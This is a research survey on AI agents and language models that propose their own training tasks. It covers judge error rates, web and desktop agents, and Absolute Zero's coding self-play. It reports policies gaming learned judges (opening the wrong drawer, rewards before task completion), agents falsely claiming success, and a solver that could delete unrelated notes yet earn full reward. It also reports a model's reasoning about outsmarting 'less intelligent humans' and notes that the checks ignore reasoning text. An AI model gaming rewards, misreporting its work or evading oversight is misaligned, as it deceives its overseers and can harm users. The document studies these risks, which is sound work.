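Suppose t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. In 1,000 attempts at a task with p = 0.1, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half the rewards are false. If p is 0.02, it accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures, and about 84% of the rewards are false. The table compares this judge with GPT-5's measured rates and with an imaginary judge that makes far fewer false alarms:

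| Judge | False rewards at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 84% |
| t = 0.66, f = 0.10 (GPT-5 in *OSCAR*) | 13% | 58% | 88% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 35% |

Across each row, the judge stays the same and only the tasks get harder. A proposer that is rewarded more for difficult tasks therefore lowers the quality of the judge's rewards, even if the judge never changes. More than half the rewards are false once f/t exceeds p/(1 − p). SIMA 2's task setter asks for instructions the agent can probably carry out, which keeps p higher and so also limits this problem.

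Whether a judge over-reports or under-reports success also depends on p, the true success rate. *OSCAR* concludes that its judge under-reports success, and on the test clips it did, finding 38 successes where people found 50. But with the same error rates, the judge would over-report success whenever p is below about 23%. At p = 10%, for example, it would report a success rate of 15.6%.

These calculations apply to any judge that makes mistakes, including majority votes among a solver's own answers and language models that assess tasks on websites.

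### How an impossible task comes to look half-learned

The judge's errors also affect what the proposer learns. The measured success rate is q = pt + (1 − p)f, which never falls below f. If the judge wrongly accepts 30% of failures (f = 0.3), an impossible task has a measured success rate of 30%. Its learnability is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. If the judge also accepts 90% of real successes (t = 0.9), a task that the solver completes half the time gets 0.24, so the score hardly separates the two tasks.

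Rewards for difficulty have the same problem. The *CompassPlay* reward, one minus the solver's share of successes, excludes tasks on which every attempt fails. But with eight attempts at an impossible task and f = 0.3, the judge has a 94% chance of wrongly accepting at least one, and the proposer then earns about 0.7 on average. Even with f = 0.1, the chance is 57%. An admission filter that rejects tasks with no successes would let impossible tasks through equally often.

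A designer who knows t and f can correct for this with p = (q − f)/(t − f), which gives zero for the impossible task. But FailBench's results for assembly and for moving objects suggest that f can differ greatly between tasks, so an average f could be badly wrong for the tasks a proposer comes to favour.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a robot system in which judging errors could have both effects. The robot chooses its own practice tasks in a real workspace and compares images to decide whether it succeeded. It uses that judgment to improve its policy and to choose later tasks.

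### When the solver trains against the judge

So far f has been a fixed number, but training can raise it by reinforcing failures that the judge tends to accept. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy trained only on rewards from a VLM that had received no task-specific examples. The rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. When the task was fitting a nut, for example, the VLM gave rewards before the robot had finished.

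*CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot policy to open a drawer, using a learned model that scored camera images as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. The judge scored real successes highest, but it also scored opening the wrong drawer much higher than most other failures, because it looked like progress. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The same thing happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

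Two common checks would have missed this, because the judge separated successes from failures and the success rate rose. The researchers propose that, before training, a designer also collect attempts by the untrained policy and check whether any type of failure scores well above the other attempts it could replace. In a system that invents its own tasks, somebody would have to repeat this check for each new type of task.

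Rewarding an agent for a task it didn't complete also seems to do more harm than failing to reward it for one it did. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents whose reward model gave false rewards did worse than agents that received no reward for following instructions.

### Programs, stricter thresholds and several judges

Checking success with a program is the best-supported defence. In *CriticHack*, repeating the training with the simulator's own signal of whether the drawer was open raised only the success rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improving systems learn from, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. It reports that demonstrated gains follow this order.

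Programs that check success need careful writing too, as OMNI-EPIC's faulty success tests showed. The SIMA Team made its screen-reading tests stricter by requiring, where possible, that the relevant text stay on the screen for several seconds, so that an agent couldn't pass by briefly opening the right menu. Relying on programs also limits the proposer to tasks that a program can check.

A designer who has to use a learned judge can make it stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that its VLM judge was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no, so it accepted an attempt only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false alarms. A stricter judge also misses more successes, but this can be worthwhile on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. For example, suppose 10% of attempts succeed. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, half of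 its rewards are false. If a stricter judge accepts 60% of successes and 2% of failures, 23% are false.

Combining several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority vote of three judges, each with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, would have a hit rate of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best judges, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost, and on assembly tasks the vote scored 0.55. Judges that all lean towards "success" in unclear cases can't correct each other. Using a single judge but first locating the part of the image that would settle the question, and showing the judge only that part, helped about as much. This raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgments and making 160 correct ones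 wrong.

### Human audits

To estimate the share of false rewards, an auditor needs to check only a sample of the attempts that the judge accepted. A sample of 100 gives an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points. A test on balanced clips, such as *OSCAR*'s, is less informative about hard tasks. Five false alarms in 50 failures are consistent with a true f between about 4% and 21%, which at p = 0.02 corresponds to roughly 76% to 94% false rewards.

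An audit also goes out of date as the solver learns new behaviour and the proposer moves to new tasks, so a designer would have to repeat it during the run. Human labels contain errors too. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced attempts whose original labels were wrong or ambiguous.

### Refusing to judge

A judge can also decline to answer. In *ProactiveVLA* (2026), a robot sets its own exploration tasks, and a separate verifier, which isn't told the final goal, marks each as passed, failed or uncertain. Under its instructions, touching a stove knob is not evidence that the knob turned, and the verifier can't answer "passed" unless the images show a change in the knob or the stove. This rule addresses the contact tasks on which FailBench's judges did worst, though a written rule can't make a model see contact more accurately.

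*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a filter that runs before the judge. It compares each attempt with a generated example of success and, for those that look similar enough, sends the VLM the least ambiguous image. The researchers report that this improves the VLM's accuracy and that their method outperformed other VLM-based methods on 12 simulated tasks. By removing obvious failures, the filter raises p in the formula for the attempts that the judge sees. The remaining failures are those that most resemble success, so f may be higher among them than before.

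The designer also has to decide how an "uncertain" verdict affects the proposer's reward. If it counts as a failure, a proposer rewarded for difficulty gains by setting tasks that the camera can't see properly. If such tasks bring no reward, the proposer has a reason to avoid them, and the solver gets less practice at anything that depends on touch. A designer who wants the robot to learn to screw a lid on a jar would then need a better sensor or a program that reads one. Four of FailBench's sources had recorded force or sound, but none of the 13 judges used those recordings.

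## Self-proposed tasks on live websites and operating systems

A designer can add a force sensor to a robot but can't add anything to somebody else's website. An agent that books a table through a web browser sees only what any visitor sees, and the designer can't read the restaurant's database to check whether the booking went through.

Live websites also change without notice. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, tested their agent on only 557 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark built on 15 real websites, because changes to Google Flights and Booking had made the tasks on those sites impossible. Unlike a simulator, a live site cannot be reset to its state before an agent posted a review. Actions on a live site also affect other people. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, point out that agents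 visiting online shops can distort the visitor statistics that companies use to set prices. An operating system is easier to work with because a designer can run a private copy and restore it.

Researchers have created tasks for live websites and operating systems in two ways. Some have a model write a task and then let an agent attempt it. Others have a program or a model act in the environment first, then write a task that fits what happened.

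### PAE: tasks written from a site's name

PAE's proposer is a vision-language model, Claude 3 Sonnet in the main experiments. For well-known sites it receives only the site's name, since its training data covers what people do on a site like Amazon. In some experiments it also receives screenshots that the researchers took while carrying out typical tasks. The researchers prompt the model to imagine the site's most likely user and write 25 tasks at a time. Each task should take three to seven steps, need no sign-in, and be something the judge can check from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer.

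The judge, also Claude 3 Sonnet, uses those screenshots and the answer to label each attempt a success or failure. The solver, the open vision-language model LLaVa-1.6, has at most ten steps per task. It almost never succeeded at first, so Zhou and colleagues trained it to imitate 11,220 recorded attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 other sites. It then practised the proposed tasks and learned to imitate the attempts that the judge had accepted. The proposer wrote its tasks (100,000 for the live sites) before the solver began practising, and did not learn from the results.

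Practice raised the smaller LLaVa model's success rate on WebVoyager from 14.9% to 22.3%, and the larger model's from 22.2% to 33.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored both the practice and these tests, but people who reviewed 200 attempts per method disagreed with its scores only 8.6% of the time. The researchers also used WebArena, a set of offline copies of websites where programs check success. On a selection of its tasks, about half of which the researchers had rewritten to be easier, the smaller model improved from 18.0% to 24.6%. The programs were also imperfect, since on the original versions of the rewritten tasks, about half of the agent's few successes were guesses of "no" or "N/A" that happened to match the expected answer.

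Tasks written from a website's name alone could be impossible. One asked for the nearest cinema to an address in Chicago and its current showtimes, but OpenStreetMap doesn't list showtimes. Adding screenshots raised the smaller model's success on WebArena's map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7% but made little difference on its shopping and forum tasks, which were simpler.

Zhou and colleagues also tried having Claude write a program to check each task, as OMNI-EPIC's model did. On a website, however, Claude had to guess what success would look like, and it often made up a web address for the agent to reach, so most tasks became impossible to learn. Judging every step instead of the outcome was worse. The judge rated individual steps too generously, and the agent ended up performing worse than when it started.

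The proposer and judge didn't have to be better agents than the solver. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, completed only 7.5% of the WebArena tasks itself, but with it as both proposer and judge, the solver improved from 18.0% to 23.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that thinking up a task and recognising success are easier than navigating the site, though they list the unreliability of open models as judges among PAE's limitations.

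### InSTA: one task for each of 150,000 sites

PAE practised on 13 live sites. Trabucco and colleagues built InSTA (Internet-Scale Training for Agents) to cover far more. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B the address of each of the million highest-ranked sites in a public web crawl. For each site, the model either wrote a task of up to 20 words or answered "N/A" to skip it. The prompt told it to skip harmful or adult sites, sites that require an account, and addresses not meant for people. The model skipped 85%, leaving about 150,000 sites with one task each. An agent running on the same model attempted the tasks, and the model judged the attempts.

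Trabucco and colleagues measured each stage on about 100 sites:

| Who did the work | Correctly sorting suitable from unsuitable sites | Writing tasks that people could complete | Judging whether an attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 75% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 89% | 78.0% |
| People | 75% | 54% | (human labels were the standard) |

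The paper's figures of 97%, 89% and 82.6% come from different models, and Llama, the model used at full scale, achieved none of them. If its 75% feasibility rate holds for all 150,000 tasks, about 37,000 were impossible.

Llama's filter caught all 50 unsuitable sites in the test but also rejected 15 of the 50 suitable ones. With a sample this small, the filter could still miss about 6% of unsuitable sites in general. The human comparison is weak because it rests on one person who judged each site from its address without visiting it. Human-written tasks were as feasible as the models' on popular sites, but only 40% were feasible on obscure ones.

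The agent completed 16.7% of the tasks, counting only those that the judge accepted with full confidence. In the test, 87% of such acceptances were correct. The researchers also removed very short attempts and those where the site blocked the agent or returned an error, which left 7,463 successful recordings. They used most of these to train other agents by imitation.

The recordings helped most when human data were scarce. Mind2Web and WebLINX are benchmarks based on human demonstrations, mainly on popular sites. With only 32 recorded human actions, adding InSTA's data increased the share of correct steps by 89.5% on Mind2Web and 122.1% on WebLINX, relative to human data alone. With all the human data, adding InSTA's data made little difference on the benchmarks' own tests. It raised accuracy by about 150% on 500 held-out InSTA recordings, but Llama had written, carried out and judged those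 tasks, so that test measures similarity to Llama's behaviour as well as skill on unfamiliar sites.

### ZeroGUI: desktop tasks, including impossible ones

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same sequence to desktop computers and phones. GPT-4o receives a screenshot of an Ubuntu desktop and some example tasks, then writes ten new tasks that should follow the examples' "content, type, and distribution". It wrote more than 4,000 Ubuntu tasks, and the researchers drew 725 for training. The solver, UI-TARS-7B, attempts each task 64 times and learns through a version of GRPO.

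The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives every screenshot of an attempt but not the agent's own statements, because an agent that wrongly claims success can mislead it. It evaluates each attempt four times, and the attempt counts as a success only if all four verdicts are yes. On hand-labelled attempts, 44.3% of the successes it reported were real when it received the agent's statements and gave only one verdict. The stricter setup raised this to 61.5%, which still left more than a third of the rewards false.

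The test was OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 hand-written desktop tasks. Training on the generated tasks raised success from 17.7% to 18.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. A second stage raised it to 20.2%, but that stage used the benchmark's own tasks for training, with rewards from the learned judge.

Overall success changed little because the agent improved on possible tasks but got worse on impossible ones. OSWorld contains 30 impossible tasks, on which the right response is to declare failure. Training on generated tasks raised success on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 14.7%. Judging from the totals, success on the impossible ones fell from about 90% to 58%, then rose to about 70% after the second stage. Yang and colleagues suspect that false rewards made the agent overconfident, and that the judge lacks the knowledge of particular programs needed to recognise an impossible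 request.

They limited the damage by asking GPT-4o to include some impossible tasks on purpose. In a smaller experiment with three applications, agents trained with these tasks correctly declined 41.3% of impossible requests, compared with 22.1% for agents trained without them. Filtering out every impossible task would have removed practice the agent needs, but the judge has to be able to identify which tasks are impossible.

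### OS-Genesis: clicking first and naming the task afterwards

A proposer that has seen only a name or a screenshot has to guess what a site or program can do. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, avoid some of this guesswork by exploring first. Their environments are an Android emulator and WebArena's offline sites. The method works as follows:

1. A program clicks, types and scrolls its way through the buttons and fields it finds, saving a screenshot before and after each action. GPT-4o supplies any text to type.
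2. GPT-4o describes what each action did, for example "click the dropdown to display options".
3. It then names a larger goal that this action could serve, such as "configure application settings".
4. GPT-4o attempts the larger goal from the beginning.
5. It also scores the attempt from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence. Training draws each attempt with a probability proportional to its score, so an attempt that scores 5 appears five times as often as one that scores 1.

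Unlike Alice in asymmetric self-play, OS-Genesis carries out only one action of each task before naming the task, so the larger goal may be impossible even if the button involved exists.

Sun and colleagues compared OS-Genesis with having GPT-4o propose tasks from screenshots and examples. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 17.4% after training on 1,000 OS-Genesis attempts, 6.3% after 1,000 attempts at the screenshot-based tasks, and 9.8% after 1,500. On WebArena, the scores were 10.8%, 7.1% and 5.4% respectively, and the untrained model scored 7.5%. GPT-4o carried out the tasks in every case, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and from how training used the attempts.

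### Explorer-Zero: checkpoints from the proposer's own attempt

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the proposer complete its own task. It runs in three simulated environments rather than on live sites: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory; and AppWorld, a set of apps that agents control through program calls. All three let the researchers reset the world and read its state.

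The proposer explores, announces a task, and then carries it out. Whenever it finishes a meaningful part, it can declare a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. It succeeds if its final state has the same relevant changes as the proposer's. The check uses neither a learned judge nor a program written by a model.

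Before the solver trains on a task, a rule-based filter checks that the proposer formally submitted it, that no two subtasks are near-duplicates, and that every app or object in the description appeared in the proposer's own attempt. The filter might not catch a description that names the right apps but misstates what the proposer did with them.

Unlike the proposers in PAE and InSTA, this one also learns. For a valid task that the solver completes with frequency p, its reward is

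1 − |2p − 1| + w₁K + w₂A,

where K is the number of non-redundant subtasks, A is the number of different kinds of action the proposer used, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the designers choose. The first part is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0.2 when it succeeds a tenth of the time. Invalid tasks earn nothing.

The solver receives 1 for reaching the final state and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed. This partial credit helps because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. If the solver succeeds in 2% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, and they would all receive 0 if only the final state were rewarded. If the task has one subtask, which half of the failed attempts complete, the chance that eight failures all receive the same reward is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. However, a solver that completes every subtask without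 reaching the final state also receives 1.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. These are success rates in per cent:

| Proposer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the task without acting | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Acts first, and only the final state counts | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Acts first, and subtasks count too | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

The first two rows differ in the test used as well as in the order of events. When the proposer didn't act, the test was the final state that the solver reached most often, which could be wrong. Adding subtasks likewise changed both the proposed tasks and the solver's reward.

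A reward for declaring subtasks could encourage padding, so Liu and colleagues traced which of the proposer's steps in AppWorld contributed to the final result. The share of contributing steps was higher with subtasks than without, and the proposer made fewer program calls. During training, the average number of declared subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3.

The strongest competing method that Liu and colleagues tested was Self-Challenging, also from 2026. Its model doesn't learn, but uses tools to explore and writes each task along with a program to check it, a sample solution and examples of failure. In their implementation, Self-Challenging reached 66.4% on ALFWorld, 35.7% on ScienceWorld and 51.9% on AppWorld, compared with 85.1%, 42.9% and 59.7% for Explorer-Zero.

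### How close the tasks come to what people want

Three of the systems allow a direct comparison between proposed and human-written tasks as training material or as feasible requests:

| System and measure | Proposed tasks | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InSTA: tasks that people could complete | 75% to 89% | 54% |
| ZeroGUI: success on OSWorld after training with a learned judge | 18.2% | 18.2% |
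| Explorer-Zero: success on ALFWorld | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Explorer-Zero: success on ScienceWorld | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Explorer-Zero: success on AppWorld | 59.7% | 62.7% |

The human-written tasks in ZeroGUI were the test tasks themselves, which should have given them an advantage. Those in Explorer-Zero came with the benchmarks' own reliable success checks, so its comparison covers both tasks and judges. Writing such tasks and checks takes a lot of human work; Liu and colleagues cite five months for AppWorld's. Agents that trained on proposed tasks and then on human-written ones got the best results, 98.6%, 63.3% and 69.2% on the three benchmarks, but they also trained for 200 more steps than agents that used only human-written tasks.

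Agents learned more from GPT-4o's attempts at 500 OS-Genesis tasks than from its attempts at 500 human-written phone tasks. Sun and colleagues think some human-written tasks didn't match the state of the apps, and that GPT-4o misread others. Recordings of people carrying out human-written tasks were better training data, and agents trained on OS-Genesis data reached a little over 80% of the success rate those recordings gave.

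PAE didn't train an agent on human-written tasks, but one of its experiments shows why success on proposed tasks isn't enough. A version of the solver trained to act without first writing out its reasoning improved on the proposed tasks, yet did much worse than the standard version on the human-written WebArena tests.

None of these studies compares its tasks with a record of what real users ask for. The benchmarks reflect researchers' ideas of useful requests. Zhou and colleagues call WebVoyager's tasks human-annotated, but they had Claude 3 Sonnet write 500 more for other sites using a similar procedure. InSTA's most common categories, such as news, recipes and product information, sound like things people look up, but the prompt allowed only tasks that look up information. OS-Genesis starts from what an app's buttons do, so it can find functions that people overlook as well as ones that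 nobody needs.

Examples in the prompt bring the proposed tasks closer to a chosen target. In ZeroGUI's smaller experiment, removing them lowered success from 27.2% to 22.3%. Sun and colleagues also found that human-written instructions varied widely, but the actions people used to carry them out did not. A system that rewards variety in actions, as Explorer-Zero does, may therefore practise many actions that users rarely need.

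### How designers limit harm, and what it costs

The simplest limit on self-proposed tasks is a list of permitted sites. PAE's larger model gained 10.8 percentage points on the sites where it practised but only 5.3 on other sites, though the smaller model gained about equally on both. InSTA replaces the short list with a content filter, which admits far more sites but excludes social media, forums and anything else behind a login, where people do much of what they might want an agent to do.

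The prompts in PAE and InSTA exclude tasks that need a login, and InSTA's also excludes tasks that would change a site. An agent can therefore learn to find the price of a train ticket but not to buy one or ask for a refund. These rules restrict only which tasks are proposed. InSTA's agent controls the browser through a general-purpose software library, so the rules don't stop it from pressing "buy" while looking for a price. A designer could block purchases and form submissions in the browser itself, but this could also block searches on sites where searching uses a form.

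InSTA also limits each agent to ten actions per site, about 30 seconds on average, and trains afterwards from recordings without returning to the sites. These limits keep the extra traffic small, but they also rule out long tasks and the repeated attempts that other systems use to estimate a success rate. Without that estimate, a designer can't choose tasks by learnability or calculate GRPO's advantages. This is one reason a method like ZeroGUI's, which makes 64 attempts per task, should run on a private machine.

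Offline copies give the strongest protection, because an agent can buy, post and delete in a copy and the designer can reset it afterwards. But skills may not carry over between copies and real sites. When Zhou and colleagues moved an agent trained on live sites to WebArena's offline sites, its skills transferred poorly, and it needed thousands more demonstrations. They suggest that one reason is that commercial map sites understand a search like "pittsburgh to new york", while WebArena's map returns nothing. An agent trained only on copies could have similar difficulty on live sites.

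Practising in a copy of a system doesn't teach an agent to be careful. In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero's test compares only the apps that the proposer changed and that the task mentions, so a solver that pays the right bill but also deletes someone's notes in another app can still earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks measure whether a task is done, not whether it is safe or appropriate, and call for access controls, restricted actions and human oversight outside the benchmarks. In 2026, developers reported that agents in training or evaluation had reached outside systems, but none of these five papers, most of which are older, links such an incident to self-proposed tasks.

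Trabucco and colleagues suggest that website owners could publish a standard file called agents.txt, listing which pages agents may use and how often, much as robots.txt does for search engines. Owners could also provide "playgrounds", practice versions of their sites with simulated data, where an agent could learn to buy a ticket without paying for it. This would work only on sites whose owners had built a playground and kept it up to date.

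## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own coding problems

The designer of a web agent often can't tell whether a task is possible or whether the agent completed it. Short computer programs mostly avoid both difficulties, because running a program on an input shows whether it works and produces the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to train one language model that both writes small Python problems and solves them, with a Python interpreter checking its work in both roles. People supply no training problems or answers, but the model has already learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so "zero" describes only this last stage of training.

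### Three problems from one program

Every problem comes from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i an input and o = p(i) the output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output. Hiding one part of the triplet gives a problem:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | When Python accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | It equals the real output |
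| Abduction | Program and output | Input | The program turns it into the given output |
| Induction | Five input-output pairs and a short message | Program | It gives the right output for all ten pairs, including five hidden ones |

Each problem has at least one solution, the hidden part of the triplet, much as Alice's own actions solved the tasks she set in asymmetric self-play. For induction, the proposer takes a program from the store of earlier problems and writes ten inputs for it and a message about what the program does.

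In one abduction problem, the model had written a function that takes a list of numbers and a target, computes the running totals of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. Python ran it and got 1. The solver then had to find an input that gives 1. It tried [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1]. Its totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the function returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer counted as correct because running it in Python gave the same output. Going by the model's own description of the function, [1, 1] would also have worked.

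Python checks only the solver's final answer. In one induction problem, the solver received a message with instructions to sort a list, multiply the element at position i by n − i, and add up the results, which left little to work out. In its reasoning, the solver wrongly claimed that one of the given outputs should be 13 instead of 17, but it still wrote the correct program, which earns the full reward.

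### The seed, the prompt and the checks

The designers provided one seed triplet, a function that returns its input unchanged. Before training, the model writes a few hundred more triplets from this seed. During training, each prompt for a deduction or abduction problem shows the proposer six earlier triplets and asks for something different. When Zhao and colleagues started instead from programs in a collection of human-written coding problems, the model did better on coding tests at first but levelled off at about the same score, and did worse in mathematics.

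The prompt directs the content more than the seed does. In it, the designers ask for a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject", and suggest ingredients such as trees, graphs and recursion. They therefore still chose the kind of problem, through instructions in plain language.

A proposed program must pass three checks:

1. It runs without an error and returns something.
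2. It uses none of the modules on a forbidden list, such as those for random numbers, the clock or starting other processes.
3. It returns the same output when Python runs it twice.

The third check is only approximate. A program that gives an unusual output one time in ten would pass it 82% of the time. The published code also does both runs in one Python session. When a session starts, Python fixes the order in which it reads out a set of words, so a program that depends on this order could pass and then give a different output in another session.

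The second check relies on a list of names, which is weak protection. Zhao and colleagues say they restrict shutil, a module that can delete whole folders, but it isn't on their published list of 15 entries. They recommend using an outside code-running service for greater safety.

None of the checks tests whether a problem is interesting or useful. Every valid triplet enters the store, even if it earned the proposer no reward, and can then appear as an example in later prompts.

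### Rewards for the two roles

The solver tries each problem eight times. As in *CompassPlay*, the proposer earns a difficulty reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. A proposal that fails the admission checks earns −1, and this penalty also trains the proposer to avoid writing problems that would fail them. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

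The proposer's reward is highest, at 0.875, for a problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and falls to 0.5 for a problem the solver gets right half the time. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

### What training achieved and what the proposer's reward added

Zhao and colleagues measured progress on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which the proposer saw. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. With Absolute Zero training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised for programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model of the same size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-made problems, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8. In mathematics alone, the trained coder model scored 39.1,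 while a model trained on 484,000 human-made problems scored 45.8. Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

The gain in mathematics is more surprising, since the model wrote only coding problems for itself. Its average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, while models trained on human-written coding problems gained 0.65 points on average.

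Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using the general 7B model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No earlier triplets in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
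| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The full system gained 7.0 points, 5.6 of them without training the proposer. Showing the proposer its earlier work added 3.0 points, about twice as much as rewarding the proposer did. For a designer, the prompt and the set of problem types are therefore at least as useful as the proposer's reward.

Several attempts to improve the proposer failed. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference, and complexity and variety both rose during training without them. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrote a wrapper that returned the old program's result. Some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. The researchers tried removing these variables, but the model did worse on its own problems, so they left them in.

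### The passage about outsmarting humans

When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, they found worrying passages in its reasoning, which they called "uh-oh moments". In the one they published, from training step 132, the model set out to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

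The proposer wrote the passage, and its instructions explain much of it. Its prompt calls for a program whose output a test subject will find hard to predict, and its reward is highest when the solver usually fails. Both encourage text about defeating readers, and the passage describes no action beyond writing a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues say they saw several such passages, but they don't report how often they occurred or whether the untrained Llama wrote similar things when given the same prompt. One example therefore can't show whether self-play made the model hostile.

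The passage does show a gap in the controls. The checks apply to the program and the rewards to the solver's answers, so neither depends on what the model writes while it reasons. Only someone reading the transcripts could have found the passage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs still needs oversight, even though it doesn't need people to write problems.

### Harder problems and less varied answers

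Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the Absolute Zero code on the 3B and 7B coder models to find out what changes during training. They collected 800 deduction problems from different points in a run and had the trained and untrained 7B models attempt each one eight times. The models solved later problems less often and wrote longer answers to them, so the proposer was writing harder problems as training went on.

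Meanwhile, the model's output became less varied. Chae and colleagues measured this with policy entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. With two possible words, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Entropy fell throughout training, faster in some setups than in others. It stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role, and higher in a 3B run without proposer training than in the standard run.

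This loss of variety also affects the proposer. If all eight attempts at a problem give the same answer, s is 0 or 1 and the proposer receives no reward, however well suited the problem was. The problems themselves did not necessarily become more alike. Zhao and colleagues found that new programs differed more from the examples in the prompt as training went on, though longer programs could explain part of the increase.

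Chae and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts at a benchmark problem was correct. The trained models did better with few attempts. The untrained ones did slightly better with many, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. If an untrained model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, whereas a model that always gives the same wrong answer will never succeed. The researchers infer that self-play mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. They also prove that this kind of training can't produce an answer to which the original model gave zero probability. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit applies to extremely unlikely answers.

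They also tried replacing the proposer's reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, Explorer-Zero's measure of difficulty. Final accuracy was 2% lower. They studied one system and two small models, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the proposer's reward contributes little.

### Seven runs with and without the filter

Absolute Zero always uses its admission filter, so its results can't show how much the filter matters. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on deduction problems in a similar loop. Its filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any response the system can parse becomes a training problem.

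They also varied the rewards. In one version, each solver attempt earns 1 if it matches Python's output. In another, it earns the share of the 16 attempts in its group that gave the same answer. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed. Unlike the formula in Absolute Zero, this one rewards the proposer for problems that the solver never gets right.

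The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language. The table gives the accuracy for both tasks, with the untrained model's accuracy in the headings:

| Proposer's reward checks against | Solver's reward depends on | Filter | Python (0.14) | Small language (0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Execution | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Execution | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
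| Execution | Execution | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Execution | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Execution | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Pu and colleagues did not run the eighth combination, in which the proposer checks against its own claim, the solver's reward depends on execution, and the filter is on.

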